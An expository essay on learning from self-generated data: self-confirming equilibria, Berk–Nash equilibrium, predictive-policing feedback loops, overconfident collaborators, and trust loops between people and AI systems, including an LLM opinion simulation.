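Someone who cares about the future has a reason to try an action that looks worse today, because she can keep using it if it works well. Economists call this exploration. Fudenberg and Levine analyse a choice like the bookkeeper's, between a familiar option worth 0.5 and a new one that pays 1 or 0 with unknown probability. Let δ be the weight she gives a payoff one task later. If her belief about that probability is Beta(α, β), her best plan is to abandon the new option once α − β falls to −1 if δ = 0.5, or to −2 if δ = 0.9.

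The bookkeeper starts at 3 − 7 = −4, so she wouldn't delegate even once in either case. But a δ of 0.9 is fairly low for someone with one hard task a day, because it means a task a working month away counts only about a tenth as much as one today. With δ close enough to 1, a trial would be worthwhile for anyone who hadn't ruled out a high success rate.

Even someone willing to experiment can have bad luck and give up on an assistant that is usually right. With a prior of Beta(2,3) and δ = 0.9, she would try the assistant but stop if its failures ever outnumbered its successes. If the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, there is a 25 per cent chance that this will happen at some point.

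Fudenberg and Levine also simulated the opposite mistake, in which the new option looks better than it is. They measured the share of time a person spends on the better option, giving less weight to later periods.

| Prior for the new option | True success rate | Share when δ = 0.5 | Share when δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,3), mean 40% | 60% | 0 | 0.506 |
| Beta(1,3), mean 25% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
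| Beta(3,2), mean 60% | 40% | 0.102 | 0.392 |
| Beta(3,1), mean 75% | 25% | 0.061 | 0.475 |

People who overrate the new option always discover their mistake eventually by trying it, but people who underrate it may never try it and so never find out. Similarly, a government that wrongly expects low inflation to cause unemployment may keep inflation high and never find out that it is wrong.

Small variations in behaviour can sometimes expose a mistaken belief. Fudenberg and Levine argue that inflation and rivals' decisions constantly shift firms' real prices and would reveal a better price nearby, so they doubt that firms keep charging the wrong price for long, even though Hahn's theory allows it. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto study an advertiser that has no such outside variation to learn from, because its budget changes only with its own beliefs.

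Other small trials mislead. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses and all the investment goes to the other, so in the agency's data a country gets 3.3 on average with a monopoly and nothing without one. But if both countries refused, investors would still come and each country would get 4. The bookkeeper's trial would be similarly misleading if she delegated one task but withheld the client's files.

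### Two superstitions in the code of Hammurabi

Some false beliefs can survive even among very patient people. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) illustrates this with a law from the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, which required a person accused of a crime to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, he took the accuser's house and the accuser was put to death. The law seems to rely on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. If people would believe that, why not tell them that lightning strikes criminals, and do without accusers?

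They answer that patient people would soon expose the belief about lightning as false. Young people would try a few crimes, notice that lightning struck them no more often than anyone else, and keep committing them. Exposing the belief about the river would require someone to make a false accusation and see what happened.

Suppose that half of those who enter the river drown, whether guilty or not. Death has a payoff of −10, and a crime or a false accusation has a payoff of 1. A criminal who is truthfully accused can expect 1 − 5 = −4, so people learn to avoid crime. An accuser who tells the truth can expect −5, because half the time the accused survives and the accuser dies. A lie would bring 1 − 5 = −4, which is better. But an accuser who thinks the innocent never drown expects a lie to bring 1 − 10 = −9, so he tells the truth.

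An accuser could discover his mistake by lying, but accusers can act only after a crime, and crimes are rare. He would wait so long to use what he had learned that the benefit wouldn't justify the risk. The belief about lightning is one step off the path, since anyone can test it by committing a crime, while the belief about the river is two steps off, because someone must commit a crime and then someone else must lie about it.

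*Superstition and Rational Learning* gives a formal version of this result. A subgame-confirmed equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which behaviour one step off the path is self-confirming. In games where each player moves at most once, and under some further conditions, such an outcome can survive as people become more and more patient. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that accidents may also reveal the truth, so they put most weight on the more modest conclusion that errors two steps off the path last longer than errors one step off.

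The bookkeeper can test her belief about her assistant in one step, by delegating a task on any working day. If the assistant's record of how she wants it to answer queries from the tax office were wrong, the mistake would be harder to correct. The assistant could try a different approach only if she delegated a tax return and the office then queried it.

### Predictive policing

Police forces have deployed systems whose forecasts affect what data they later receive. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), predictive policing became more popular in the late 2000s, when the Los Angeles police chief William Bratton began working with federal officials on forecasting crime. PredPol, a well-known system, used an adapted model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime temporarily raised the forecast for its area, officers went where the forecasts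 were highest, and the crimes they discovered there went into the data for the next forecast. Officers discover crime only where they go, whereas seismographs, according to a remark cited in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), detect earthquakes wherever they happen.

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol's use against drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it would repeatedly send officers back to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They modelled the process as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two districts. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the only officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

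Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to the first district and 11 per cent of visits to the second. If patrols start out evenly split, the second district supplies 11 of every 21 new records, or 52.4 per cent. Its share of patrols then rises, which raises its share of records again. The odds that a new record comes from the second district are always 1.1 times the odds that the officer is there, so in the long run that district gets all the patrols. If the crime rates are equal, the patrols settle at a random split whose probabilities depend only on the balls in the urn at the start.

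For the two Oakland districts with the most records, a split in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7 per cent of patrols to the busier one. In the urn simulation, that district eventually received 100 per cent. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the reports are accurate and count as much as officers' discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier district about 60 per cent.

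They also found a correction, which is to discard each discovered crime with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. If a district gets 90 per cent of patrols, it loses nine in ten of its discoveries, while the other district loses one in ten. The effect of the patrols then cancels out, and new records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. This works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go.

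Once patrols stop visiting a district, the belief that it has little crime is untested, like the bookkeeper's belief about her assistant. But the error begins earlier, while officers are still visiting both districts, because the urn model uses the number of recorded crimes as a direct measure of crime. Dividing each district's recorded crimes by its number of visits could give the true rates from the same data.

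*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 field trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when the algorithm chose where to patrol and days when human analysts did. The paper notes that the trial didn't examine how police became concentrated over time. It also cites a simulation of Bogotá in which forecasts based only on victims' reports were skewed, because people in some districts report crime less often.

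Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. Hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers where recent crimes cluster, also had feedback problems. This makes the field trial harder to interpret, because a similar loop may have affected the analysts' choices. PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings, and divided officers most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster than hot spots policing, but by the same measure of police shares, a hot-spot map based on one month's data drifted fastest in five settings. In some settings the drift was towards White neighbourhoods. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the city and its records, and a simulation can't establish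 how large the error is in practice. Police still use AI maps to guide patrols, for example in Dubai (Ali, *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time*, 2026).

### Delegating without checking

The bookkeeper trusts her assistant too little, but *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) considers people who may trust AI too much. Some users accept an answer only after working through the reasoning themselves, while others accept it by default. In Hila's model, users switch between these habits depending on how competent the system seems, what errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Users who mainly want to produce a lot of work may settle into accepting answers by default, because they rarely look for the errors that would change their minds.

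People who overrate a new option, or their own work, find out only if they see the results. Suppose a bookkeeper's prior for an assistant's accuracy is Beta(7,3), which has a mean of 0.7, but the assistant is right only 30 per cent of the time. Her estimate falls to 0.5 after about ten delegated tasks if she sees every result, but it stays at 0.7 however many tasks she delegates if she never checks.

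In Hila's second kind of lock-in, each user does better by skipping checks, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief. Telling users the true error rate might change the behaviour of someone who had overrated the system, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to leave the checking to others.

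The paper is conceptual. It doesn't specify the rule for moving between habits, and Hila chose the paths it describes because they seemed plausible, without deriving them or testing them on data. The paper helps an analyst recognise untested trust and distinguish it from bad incentives, but it can't predict how often either occurs.

### Checking a loop for untested beliefs

Readers can apply this analysis by listing each belief that supports current behaviour. For each one, they can name an observation that could contradict it and check whether current behaviour ever produces that observation.

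| Belief | Behaviour it supports | What could contradict it | Does this happen now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gets 30% of hard tasks right | The bookkeeper keeps them | Results of delegated tasks or offered answers | No |
| She would accept 20% of offers | The assistant stays silent | Her responses to offers | No |
| Keeping a hard task is worth 0.5 | She keeps it | Results of her own work | Yes, if she learns of her mistakes |
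| A district without patrols has little crime | Officers stay away | Random patrols, surveys or residents' reports | Only if residents report crimes |
| Work that nobody checks is accurate | The user doesn't check it | Spot checks | Only if an error causes visible trouble |

A "no" in the last column means that the belief, if false, could go uncorrected indefinitely. A single trial may not correct it. If the bookkeeper delegated one task and it failed, her estimate would fall from 30 to 27 per cent and she would feel vindicated. If the entry is "yes" and the belief is still wrong after many observations, the learner is probably misreading the evidence, and more of the same evidence may not help.

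## Computing the best-fitting wrong belief, for one learner and for two

A hundred trials give a bookkeeper enough evidence to judge her assistant. If she still underrates it, her model may exclude its true success rate. Suppose she is certain that no assistant gets more than 45 per cent of hard tasks right, so she considers only success rates from 0.1 to 0.45. The true rate is 0.8. As before, she values keeping a task at 0.5 and delegating it at the success rate she expects.

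Her employer now makes her delegate 100 tasks, and 80 succeed. The KL divergence from the true rate is 1.36 for a believed rate of 0.1, 0.53 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.45, so the best fit is 0.45, the highest rate she considers possible. If she began with equal odds on 0.40 and 0.45, the results would shift those odds to about 2,170 to 1 in favour of 0.45. More successes would bring her estimate closer to 0.45 but never above it, and she would go back to keeping hard tasks as soon as her employer let her.

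When her prior covered every success rate, seven typical results were enough to change her mind, and a patient person might have gathered them without being told to. Here she thinks no result could make delegating the better choice, so a trial is worth nothing to her however much she cares about the future.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The forced trial fixed the bookkeeper's behaviour from outside. When a learner chooses for herself, her beliefs affect her data, so Esponda and Pouzo weight the KL divergence by behaviour:

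K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) · KL(a, θ)

Here σ(a) is the share of the time that the learner takes action a, θ is one of the descriptions in her model, and KL(a, θ) measures how badly θ predicts the results of a. Behaviour σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if she has a belief such that:

(a) every action she uses is a best response to that belief, and

(b) the belief gives positive probability only to descriptions with the smallest K(σ, θ).

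With several learners, both conditions must hold for each of them, and σ covers everyone's behaviour.

An action that nobody takes has a weight of zero, so only the model limits what a learner may believe about it. If the bookkeeper never delegates, every rate from 0.1 to 0.45 fits her data equally well. Any of these rates justifies keeping the task, so never delegating is also a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

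Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming if a learner's model contains the truth. The smallest possible K is then zero, and every best-fitting description correctly predicts the results of the actions in use. If the data also determine what would happen after every other action, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

The reverse holds for Nash equilibrium, as long as the players' models contain the truth. It can fail for self-confirming equilibrium, because a player's model may rule out the false belief that sustains the equilibrium. For example, a bookkeeper whose model allowed only success rates above 60 per cent could not believe that her assistant was right 30 per cent of the time, so she would delegate.

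A model can contain the truth in this sense even if the theory behind it is wrong. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a government thinks unemployment depends on inflation, but unemployment depends only on inflation that the public didn't expect. While the public's forecast stays the same, the government can choose constants that make its formula predict unemployment perfectly at every level of inflation. It therefore ends up with the same policy as a government with the right theory.

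### How to find an equilibrium

An analyst can start by guessing the learner's action, find the description that best fits the data that action would produce, and work out the best action under that description. If that action matches the guess, it is an equilibrium. Otherwise, the analyst can repeat these steps with the new action, or solve the best-fit and best-action conditions together as equations, which finds every equilibrium.

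Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium exists when the numbers of players, actions and outcomes are finite and the model meets some technical conditions. One of these conditions matters in practice, because if every description in the model rules out something that then happens, the KL divergence is infinite for all of them and there is no best fit.

Sometimes no single action is stable. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo trace to Yaw Nyarko's 1991 work, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and average sales are 34 at the lower price and 2 at the higher. The monopolist believes that sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true figures has α = 42 and β = 4, both outside the ranges the monopolist considers.

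If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is α = 40 and β = 3. That predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10, compared with 68 at a price of 2, so the monopolist wants to raise its price. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts revenue of more than 53 at a price of 2, compared with 20 at a price of 10, so it wants to cut its price. The only equilibrium is to charge 10 one time in 36 and 2 the rest of the time. The best fit is then α = 40 and β = 10/3, and both prices appear to earn 66.7.

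### An overconfident learner

Suppose a consultant's output is (ability + effort) × return, plus random noise. Her true ability is 1, but she is sure it is 2. The return measures how much her ability and effort yield in her line of work. The true return is 1, but she has to learn it from her results. She chooses her effort, a, to maximize her expected output minus a²/2, so her best effort equals what she believes the return to be. If she knew the true return, she would choose an effort of 1.

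With noise of this kind (normal, with a known spread), the KL divergence is half the squared gap between the average output she predicts and the true average. She can close the gap completely by choosing the return θ that solves (2 + a)θ = 1 + a. The best-fitting belief is therefore:

θ = (1 + a) / (2 + a)

Since her effort equals θ, an equilibrium requires a = (1 + a)/(2 + a), or a² + a − 1 = 0. The only positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, so her effort and her belief about the return both settle at about 0.618.

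The table shows how she might get there if she started by believing that the return was 1 and held each level of effort until the latest data outweighed the earlier data.

| Effort | Output she expects | Actual average output | Return that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 0.667 | 1.778 | 1.667 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 1.641 | 1.625 | 0.619 |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 |

She began at the correct effort but moved away from it as she learned. Her results disappointed her because she overrated herself, but she blamed the return and worked less, which made her results worse. Her average payoff fell from 1.5 to 1.427. Esponda and Pouzo take the example from a 2018 model by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, who call this kind of learning self-defeating.

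When a consultant is underconfident, each adjustment partly reverses the one before. If she thought her ability was 0.5, an effort of 1 would lead her to estimate the return at 1.333. Raising her effort to match would lower her estimate to 1.273, and it would eventually settle at 1.281.

At the equilibrium of 0.618, the overconfident consultant's forecasts are exactly right, so nothing in her results looks odd. But even evidence that could correct her belief about the return would hardly change it, because she isn't willing to question her ability. Suppose she spent half her time at an effort of 0 and half at 1. The best-fitting return would be 8/13, or 0.615. She would expect an output of 1.23 at the lower effort and get 1, and she would expect 1.85 at the higher effort and get 2. If she were willing to question her ability, she could work out from these results that ability and return are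 both 1.

### A buyer who overlooks how prices select sellers

In Esponda's 2008 model of adverse selection, a buyer forms a wrong belief because his offers determine which goods he sees. Suppose he buys used machines. Sellers value theirs at anything from £0 to £1,000, with all values equally likely, and every machine is worth £600 more to him than to its owner. He names a price, and an owner sells if she values her machine at less than that.

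He knows how likely owners are to accept each price, but he treats the value of a machine as unrelated to its owner's willingness to sell. If he offers £400, he buys machines worth an average of £200 to their owners and £800 to him. He concludes that the typical machine on the market is worth £800. He therefore calculates his expected profit at a price of p as (p/1,000) × (800 − p), which is highest at £400. His belief fits his purchases, and £400 is the best price given that belief, so he has no reason to change either.

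Offering £600 would raise his average profit per offer from £160 to £180, because it would attract better machines, worth £900 on average. He thinks it would cut his profit to £120, because he expects to pay more for the same sort of machine. If he had started at £600, he would have seen the £900 average and cut his offer to £450. That would have brought him worse machines, and he would have kept cutting his offer until he reached £400.

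His equilibrium price also depends on what he sees when he doesn't buy. If he learned the value of every machine, including those whose owners turned him down, he would correctly put the average at £1,100, offer £550 and make about £179. That would recover most of the loss here, even though he would still wrongly ignore the link between price and quality.

### Errors that survive full feedback, and errors that do no harm

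Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples follows a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so her words have no effect. But she thinks that, apart from chance, the second performance will equal the first plus the effect of what she said.

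Bad performances are usually followed by better ones and good performances by worse ones, whatever she says. Since she mostly criticises the bad ones, criticism seems to help and praise seems to do harm. Suppose an undeserved remark damages her reputation by twice the distance between the performance and the average. In equilibrium she criticises every performance up to 0.88 standard deviations above the average, which is about 81 per cent of them, although only half are below average. She already tries both responses constantly and sees all the results, so more trials would not correct her belief. A user who wrote sharply worded prompts after a chatbot's bad answers could be misled in the same way.

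Other wrong models do no harm. Suppose the tax on an income z is z²/4, income equals effort plus noise, and an effort of x costs x²/2. The tax rate rises with income, but the taxpayer thinks it is constant. If he estimates the rate by dividing his tax by his income, he gets x/4 on average. He then sets 1 − x/4 = x and chooses an effort of 0.8. If he instead fits a straight line with a fixed charge as well as a rate, the slope is x/2, which is the rate on an extra pound at his current effort. He then chooses 0.667, the optimal effort. The line gives the wrong tax for most incomes, but his decision depends only on its slope at his current effort.

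### Two learners on a joint task

Ba and Gindin (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence*, study two overconfident people who work together and learn from the results. Esponda and Pouzo give a version in which both receive the same average output:

output = (ability + a₁ + a₂ + a₁a₂) × return

The efforts are a₁ and a₂, and the last term in the brackets makes each partner's effort more productive when the other works harder. Ability is again 1, both partners think it is 2, and the true return is 1. Each partner's cost is now a² instead of a²/2. Under the earlier cost, a partner who knew the truth would always do best by choosing an effort 1 higher than the other's, so the two efforts would never settle.

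An extra unit of effort is worth (1 + the partner's effort) × return and costs 2a. If both know the truth, 2a = 1 + a, so each chooses an effort of 1. If both are mistaken and choose the same effort, the best-fitting return is:

θ = (1 + a)² / [1 + (1 + a)²]

Combining this with 2a = (1 + a)θ and writing b for 1 + a gives b³ − 2b² + 2b − 2 = 0. The only real solution is b = 1.544, so each partner settles at an effort of 0.544. Unequal efforts can't be an equilibrium, because both partners see the same output and form the same belief about the return.

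The table compares this with cases in which only one of them is mistaken.

| Situation | Learner's effort | Partner's effort | Return the learner believes in | Learner's true average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Learner mistaken, partner stays at 1 | 0.781 | 1 | 0.781 | 2.95 |
| Learner mistaken, partner knows the truth and adjusts | 0.703 | 0.851 | 0.759 | 2.66 |
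| Both mistaken | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 2.09 |

One mistaken learner does little damage if her partner keeps working. When both are mistaken, each one's lower effort reduces the output, and the other attributes the shortfall to a still lower return. Ba and Gindin call this mutually reinforcing learning. Worse beliefs account for only part of the fall in effort from 0.781 to 0.544. A learner who believed the return was 0.704 would still choose an effort of 0.704 if her partner's effort stayed at 1. The rest of the fall occurs because her effort actually is less productive when her partner does less.

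In Ba and Gindin's own model, each person overrates only his own ability and also learns about his partner's. He judges his partner using his mistaken view of the project, which can distort that judgement too. In one of their examples, two engineers' abilities add directly to their results. An engineer who underrates the project finds his partner's results surprisingly good and concludes that she is very able. If the two are equally overconfident and work equally hard, each comes to share the other's inflated self-assessment. In the version published in 2023, learners may instead explain disappointing results by underrating their partner.

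Two learners can also limit each other's errors. In Ba and Gindin's example, two venture capital firms invest in the same industry, and each firm's investment lowers the other's profit. Suppose a firm that invests e earns e × (prospects − the other firm's investment) + ability − e². The industry's true prospects are 3, each firm overrates its ability by 0.2, and the smallest possible investment is 0.5. With correct beliefs, both would invest 1. A mistaken firm whose rival stays at 1 underrates the industry and invests 0.887. If both firms are mistaken and both adjust, each invests 0.928, because its rival's lower investment makes investing more attractive.

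Both firms also earn more than they would if they knew the truth. Not counting ability, each earns 1.06 instead of 1, because the mistake partly corrects their tendency to invest too much at each other's expense. Ba and Gindin show that a learner working alone can't gain from overconfidence in this way.

### Reading the model as a person and an AI system

The two partners could be a person and an AI system preparing reports for a client. The person's effort would be her time, and the system's would be the computation it uses to draft and check them. Both would overrate what they can produce with little work and conclude from the client's lukewarm response that the project isn't worth much effort.

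This reading assumes that the system weighs the quality of the report against the amount of computation it uses, which it will do only if its developers have trained or instructed it to. It also assumes that the system has a fixed overestimate of ability, while its estimate of the return changes. An assistant trained to win the user's approval would have a different payoff, and one with a fixed computing budget would be like the partner who stays at 1.

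Ba and Gindin also assume that each partner sees all past efforts and payoffs, knows how highly the other rates his own ability, and cares only about the current period. A person rarely knows how much computation went into a draft, let alone how the system rates its own ability. The figures in the table therefore illustrate how two errors can combine, but they are not a forecast for any real pair.

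If the reading holds, a system that knew the true return but matched its effort to the person's would make her mistake worse, lowering her effort from 0.781 to 0.703. Matching is a sensible response to a partner who does less, but she would see a poorer report and lose more faith in the project. A system that kept up its effort would limit the damage. Ba and Gindin similarly suggest holding one partner's effort at the level that would be right without overconfidence, which leaves both with more accurate beliefs.

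### Small errors about what the other believes

In all these examples, the learners are right about how their partners behave. Murooka and Yamamoto (2023) drop this assumption in *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability*. Their main example has two producers who pollute the same environment. The environment's quality is a baseline minus θ times their total production, plus noise. The true damage rate θ is 0.8, and both producers consider values from 0.7 to 0.9. Each producer gains from a cleaner environment and from its own production, and its best production level is 1 minus the damage rate it believes in.

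Suppose one producer overestimates the baseline by just 0.003. This optimism does little harm if both producers know about it. The optimist finds the environment slightly worse than expected, comes to believe the damage rate is 0.808, and produces 0.192 instead of 0.2. The other producer learns the true rate.

Now suppose that neither producer knows they disagree about the baseline, that each assumes the other thinks exactly as it does, and that neither can see what the other produces. At some point, Northside believes the damage rate is 0.81 and Southside believes it is 0.79. Northside produces 0.19 and assumes that Southside does too, for a total of 0.38. But Southside produces 0.21, so the total is 0.40 and the environment is worse than Northside expected. Ignoring the small error about the baseline, Northside infers a rate of 0.8 × 0.40/0.38, or 0.842. Southside expects a total of 0.42,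 finds the environment better than it expected, and infers a rate of 0.762. Their beliefs differed by 0.02, but the rates they infer differ by 0.08.

Murooka and Yamamoto prove that if the optimism is small but not zero, the two beliefs almost surely end up at opposite ends of the range, one at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. An equilibrium close to the truth still exists, but learning leads there with probability zero. With no optimism, learning leads there with probability one, because the producers start with the same prior and see the same data, so no gap between their beliefs can open and grow.

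This doesn't happen in every setting. For symmetric games with small errors, Murooka and Yamamoto's condition for instability compares the effect of a fact with the effect of believing it. If the true damage rate were 0.01 higher, the environment would be worse by 0.004. If one producer only believed it was 0.01 higher, that producer would cut production by 0.01, and the environment would be better by 0.008. Learning is unstable when the two effects have opposite signs and the belief's effect is more than half as large as the fact's. The threshold is a half because each learner expects the other's action to move the same way as her own. If the other's action moves just as far in the opposite direction, she misjudges it by twice the effect of her own belief.

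In the joint-work example, a higher return raises output, and so does believing in a higher return, because people then work harder. Both effects are positive, so small errors of this kind shouldn't grow there. They can grow if people respond to a difficult project by working harder. In Murooka and Yamamoto's team example, difficulty lowers output directly, but believing that the project is difficult raises output by about 0.8 times as much as the difficulty itself lowers it. Suppose a person thinks a project is hard, works long hours and assumes that her AI assistant is doing the same. If the assistant's estimate of the difficulty is lower, it will do less than she expects. She will see the disappointing result and conclude that the project is even harder than she thought. When Murooka and Yamamoto change the formula so that difficulty discourages effort, the partners' beliefs settle near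 the truth.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed earlier that tiny misperceptions of other people can make learning fail in a large group. According to Murooka and Yamamoto, that result requires each person to receive only one direct clue about the truth and to learn mostly from what others do. In the pollution example, learning fails even though new evidence arrives every period. Their later paper, *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, calls the mistake interpersonal projection, in which people overestimate how far others share their view. It establishes the result for "a class of games", so an analyst needs to check whether a particular loop belongs to that class.

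### When a learner can be wrong about the other's behaviour

The simpler definition of Berk–Nash equilibrium for several players assumes that each has correct beliefs about how the others act. Esponda and Pouzo defend this assumption for cases where all actions are public and each player tracks how often the others take each one. Even then, each player treats the others' behaviour as constant, which is false while they are still learning and becomes accurate only if their behaviour stabilises. The more general 2016 definition lets a player's model include possible strategies for the others, so she can be wrong about those too.

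Neither definition covers a player who tries to influence what another learns. For example, a user might reject a good answer to teach her assistant to be briefer. Esponda and Pouzo point out that players who understood each other's learning rules could try to manipulate each other's learning, and that the result need not be a Nash equilibrium. The analyst would then have to specify what each player believes about the other's learning, what each thinks the other believes about her own, and so on without end. Murooka and Yamamoto avoid this regress by having each player assume that the other shares her view, which makes the problem solvable but is a guess about how people think.

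For a person and an AI system, the right calculation depends largely on whether each can see what the other contributes. If the person can look at a log of the assistant's checks, she can correct a wrong guess about its effort, and the joint-work calculation is a reasonable starting point. If she sees only the finished report, the analyst should also work out what she assumes the assistant did, since a wrong assumption can change what she learns from every result.

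## Checking whether the same evidence is counted twice

Double counting can make people confident of something false even while they keep receiving accurate data. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a person who combines her own information with an AI system's as if the two were independent. If the two sets of information don't overlap, this assumption does no harm. The more they overlap, the less the AI system's answer adds and the more she overweights the shared part.

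In a feedback loop this happens repeatedly, and the errors can build on each other.

### Private and combined estimates

Qiu and colleagues model a group whose members repeatedly measure something and tell each other their conclusions. Suppose the bookkeeper and her assistant both want to know the average time that clients in a large group take to pay. Payment times have a standard deviation of 10 days. In each round, she sees one payment and the assistant sees a different one.

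Each of them keeps two estimates. The private estimate, μ̂, is the average of the payments that party has seen, and its precision, p, is the number of those payments. The combined estimate, ν̂, also takes in what the other party reports, and has a precision of q. They tell each other only their combined estimates, which they update every round:

q = p + w × (the other's previous q)

ν̂ = [p × μ̂ + w × (the other's previous q) × (the other's previous ν̂)] / q

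Here w is trust. A party with w = 0 ignores the other's report, one with w = 1 accepts the report's stated precision, and one with w above 1 gives the report more weight than that precision justifies.

These equations would be correct if each report were independent evidence. Suppose w = 1. In the third round, the bookkeeper adds her three payments to a report from the assistant that is based on two of its own payments and her first. She now counts her first payment twice. In later rounds she also counts the assistant's payments more than once, because each new report includes the old ones.

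For larger groups, Qiu and colleagues put everyone's trust in a table called the trust matrix. With one AI system and two users who don't talk to each other, it looks like this:

| Listener | Trust in the AI system | Trust in user A | Trust in user B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User A | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| User B | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

In a group of N members, the AI system adds up the reports of N − 1 users, each weighted by λ₁, and each user then weights the result by λ₂. Each round trip from the users to the AI system and back multiplies the weight of old opinions by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new data can, and the combined estimates settle on a false value with probability one. If it is 1 or less, the estimates converge to the truth.

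The theorem should state that the combined estimates fail to converge to the truth. As printed, it refers to the private estimates, which can't be right because a private estimate is a plain average of accurate measurements and approaches the truth however much anyone trusts anyone else. The proof in the paper's appendix tracks the error in ν̂, the combined estimate. It relies on approximations, but an exact calculation for two parties gives the same answer.

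### Two parties with a little too much trust

Suppose the bookkeeper and her assistant each trust the other at 1.1. The round-trip multiplier is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, or about 10 per cent growth per round. After t rounds, each claims a precision of 110 × 1.1ᵗ − 10t − 110.

| Round | Payments they have seen between them | Payments' worth of evidence each claims | Share of weight on own private data |
|---|---|---|---|
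| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 75 | 13% |
| 20 | 40 | 430 | 4.7% |
| 50 | 100 | 12,303 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 200 | about 1.5 million | 0.007% |

Her private data grow by one payment a round, but the weight of the circulating opinion eventually grows by about 10 per cent a round, so new payments soon have almost no effect. In the long run, the first seven rounds keep nearly half the total weight. However many thousands of payments they see, the final estimate is typically wrong by about 1.5 days, roughly as accurate as an estimate from 42 payments. By round 50, though, each claims a margin of error of only 0.09 days.

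They can still be overconfident when trust is below the threshold. If each trusts the other at 0.9, their estimates approach the true average, but each eventually claims about five times as much evidence as the two of them have together.

With 100 users and one AI system, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in, and people surely give an AI system's opinion more than a tenth of its stated weight. At 0.11, the multiplier is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, the same as for the bookkeeper and her assistant. Lock-in in this model means that the group stops learning. If each of the 101 members measures one payment a round, the value they settle on is typically only about 0.3 days out, because even the first few rounds contain hundreds of payments. The group would settle on a badly wrong value only if the early evidence were biased, and the model assumes unbiased evidence.

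The threshold also depends on the AI system adding up its users' reports at full weight. If it gave all users together a fixed total weight of 1, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require users' trust in the system to exceed 1, regardless of the number of users. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and note that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. They extend the result to trust that differs between users and changes over time, provided that it changes slowly and the multiplier stays above 1 by some margin. The extension does not cover a user who notices the implausible precision in the table and sharply cuts her trust.

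### A simulation with language models

Qiu and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with opinions expressed in words. They had the language model GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority read the group's opinions and gave its own view. Each simulated person then revised their opinion, with a set level of trust in the authority. The simulated people and the authority updated only through the text in their prompts.

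On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the average went from about 0.5 to about 0.9 after 200 rounds. The pattern held across eight runs.

The prompts may have caused some of this, because they described the authority as an expert and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. The topics were matters of opinion, so the simulation can't show convergence on something false. The simulated people also received no new evidence that might have moved them back toward their earlier views.

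Simulated people may also be more likely to converge than real people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while networks that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They couldn't observe what people believed, so they measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were. A language model extracted concepts from the conversations, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, with narrower topics on smaller branches. The diversity score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million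 concepts, messages that stayed within a branch of a thousand concepts would score about 0.5.

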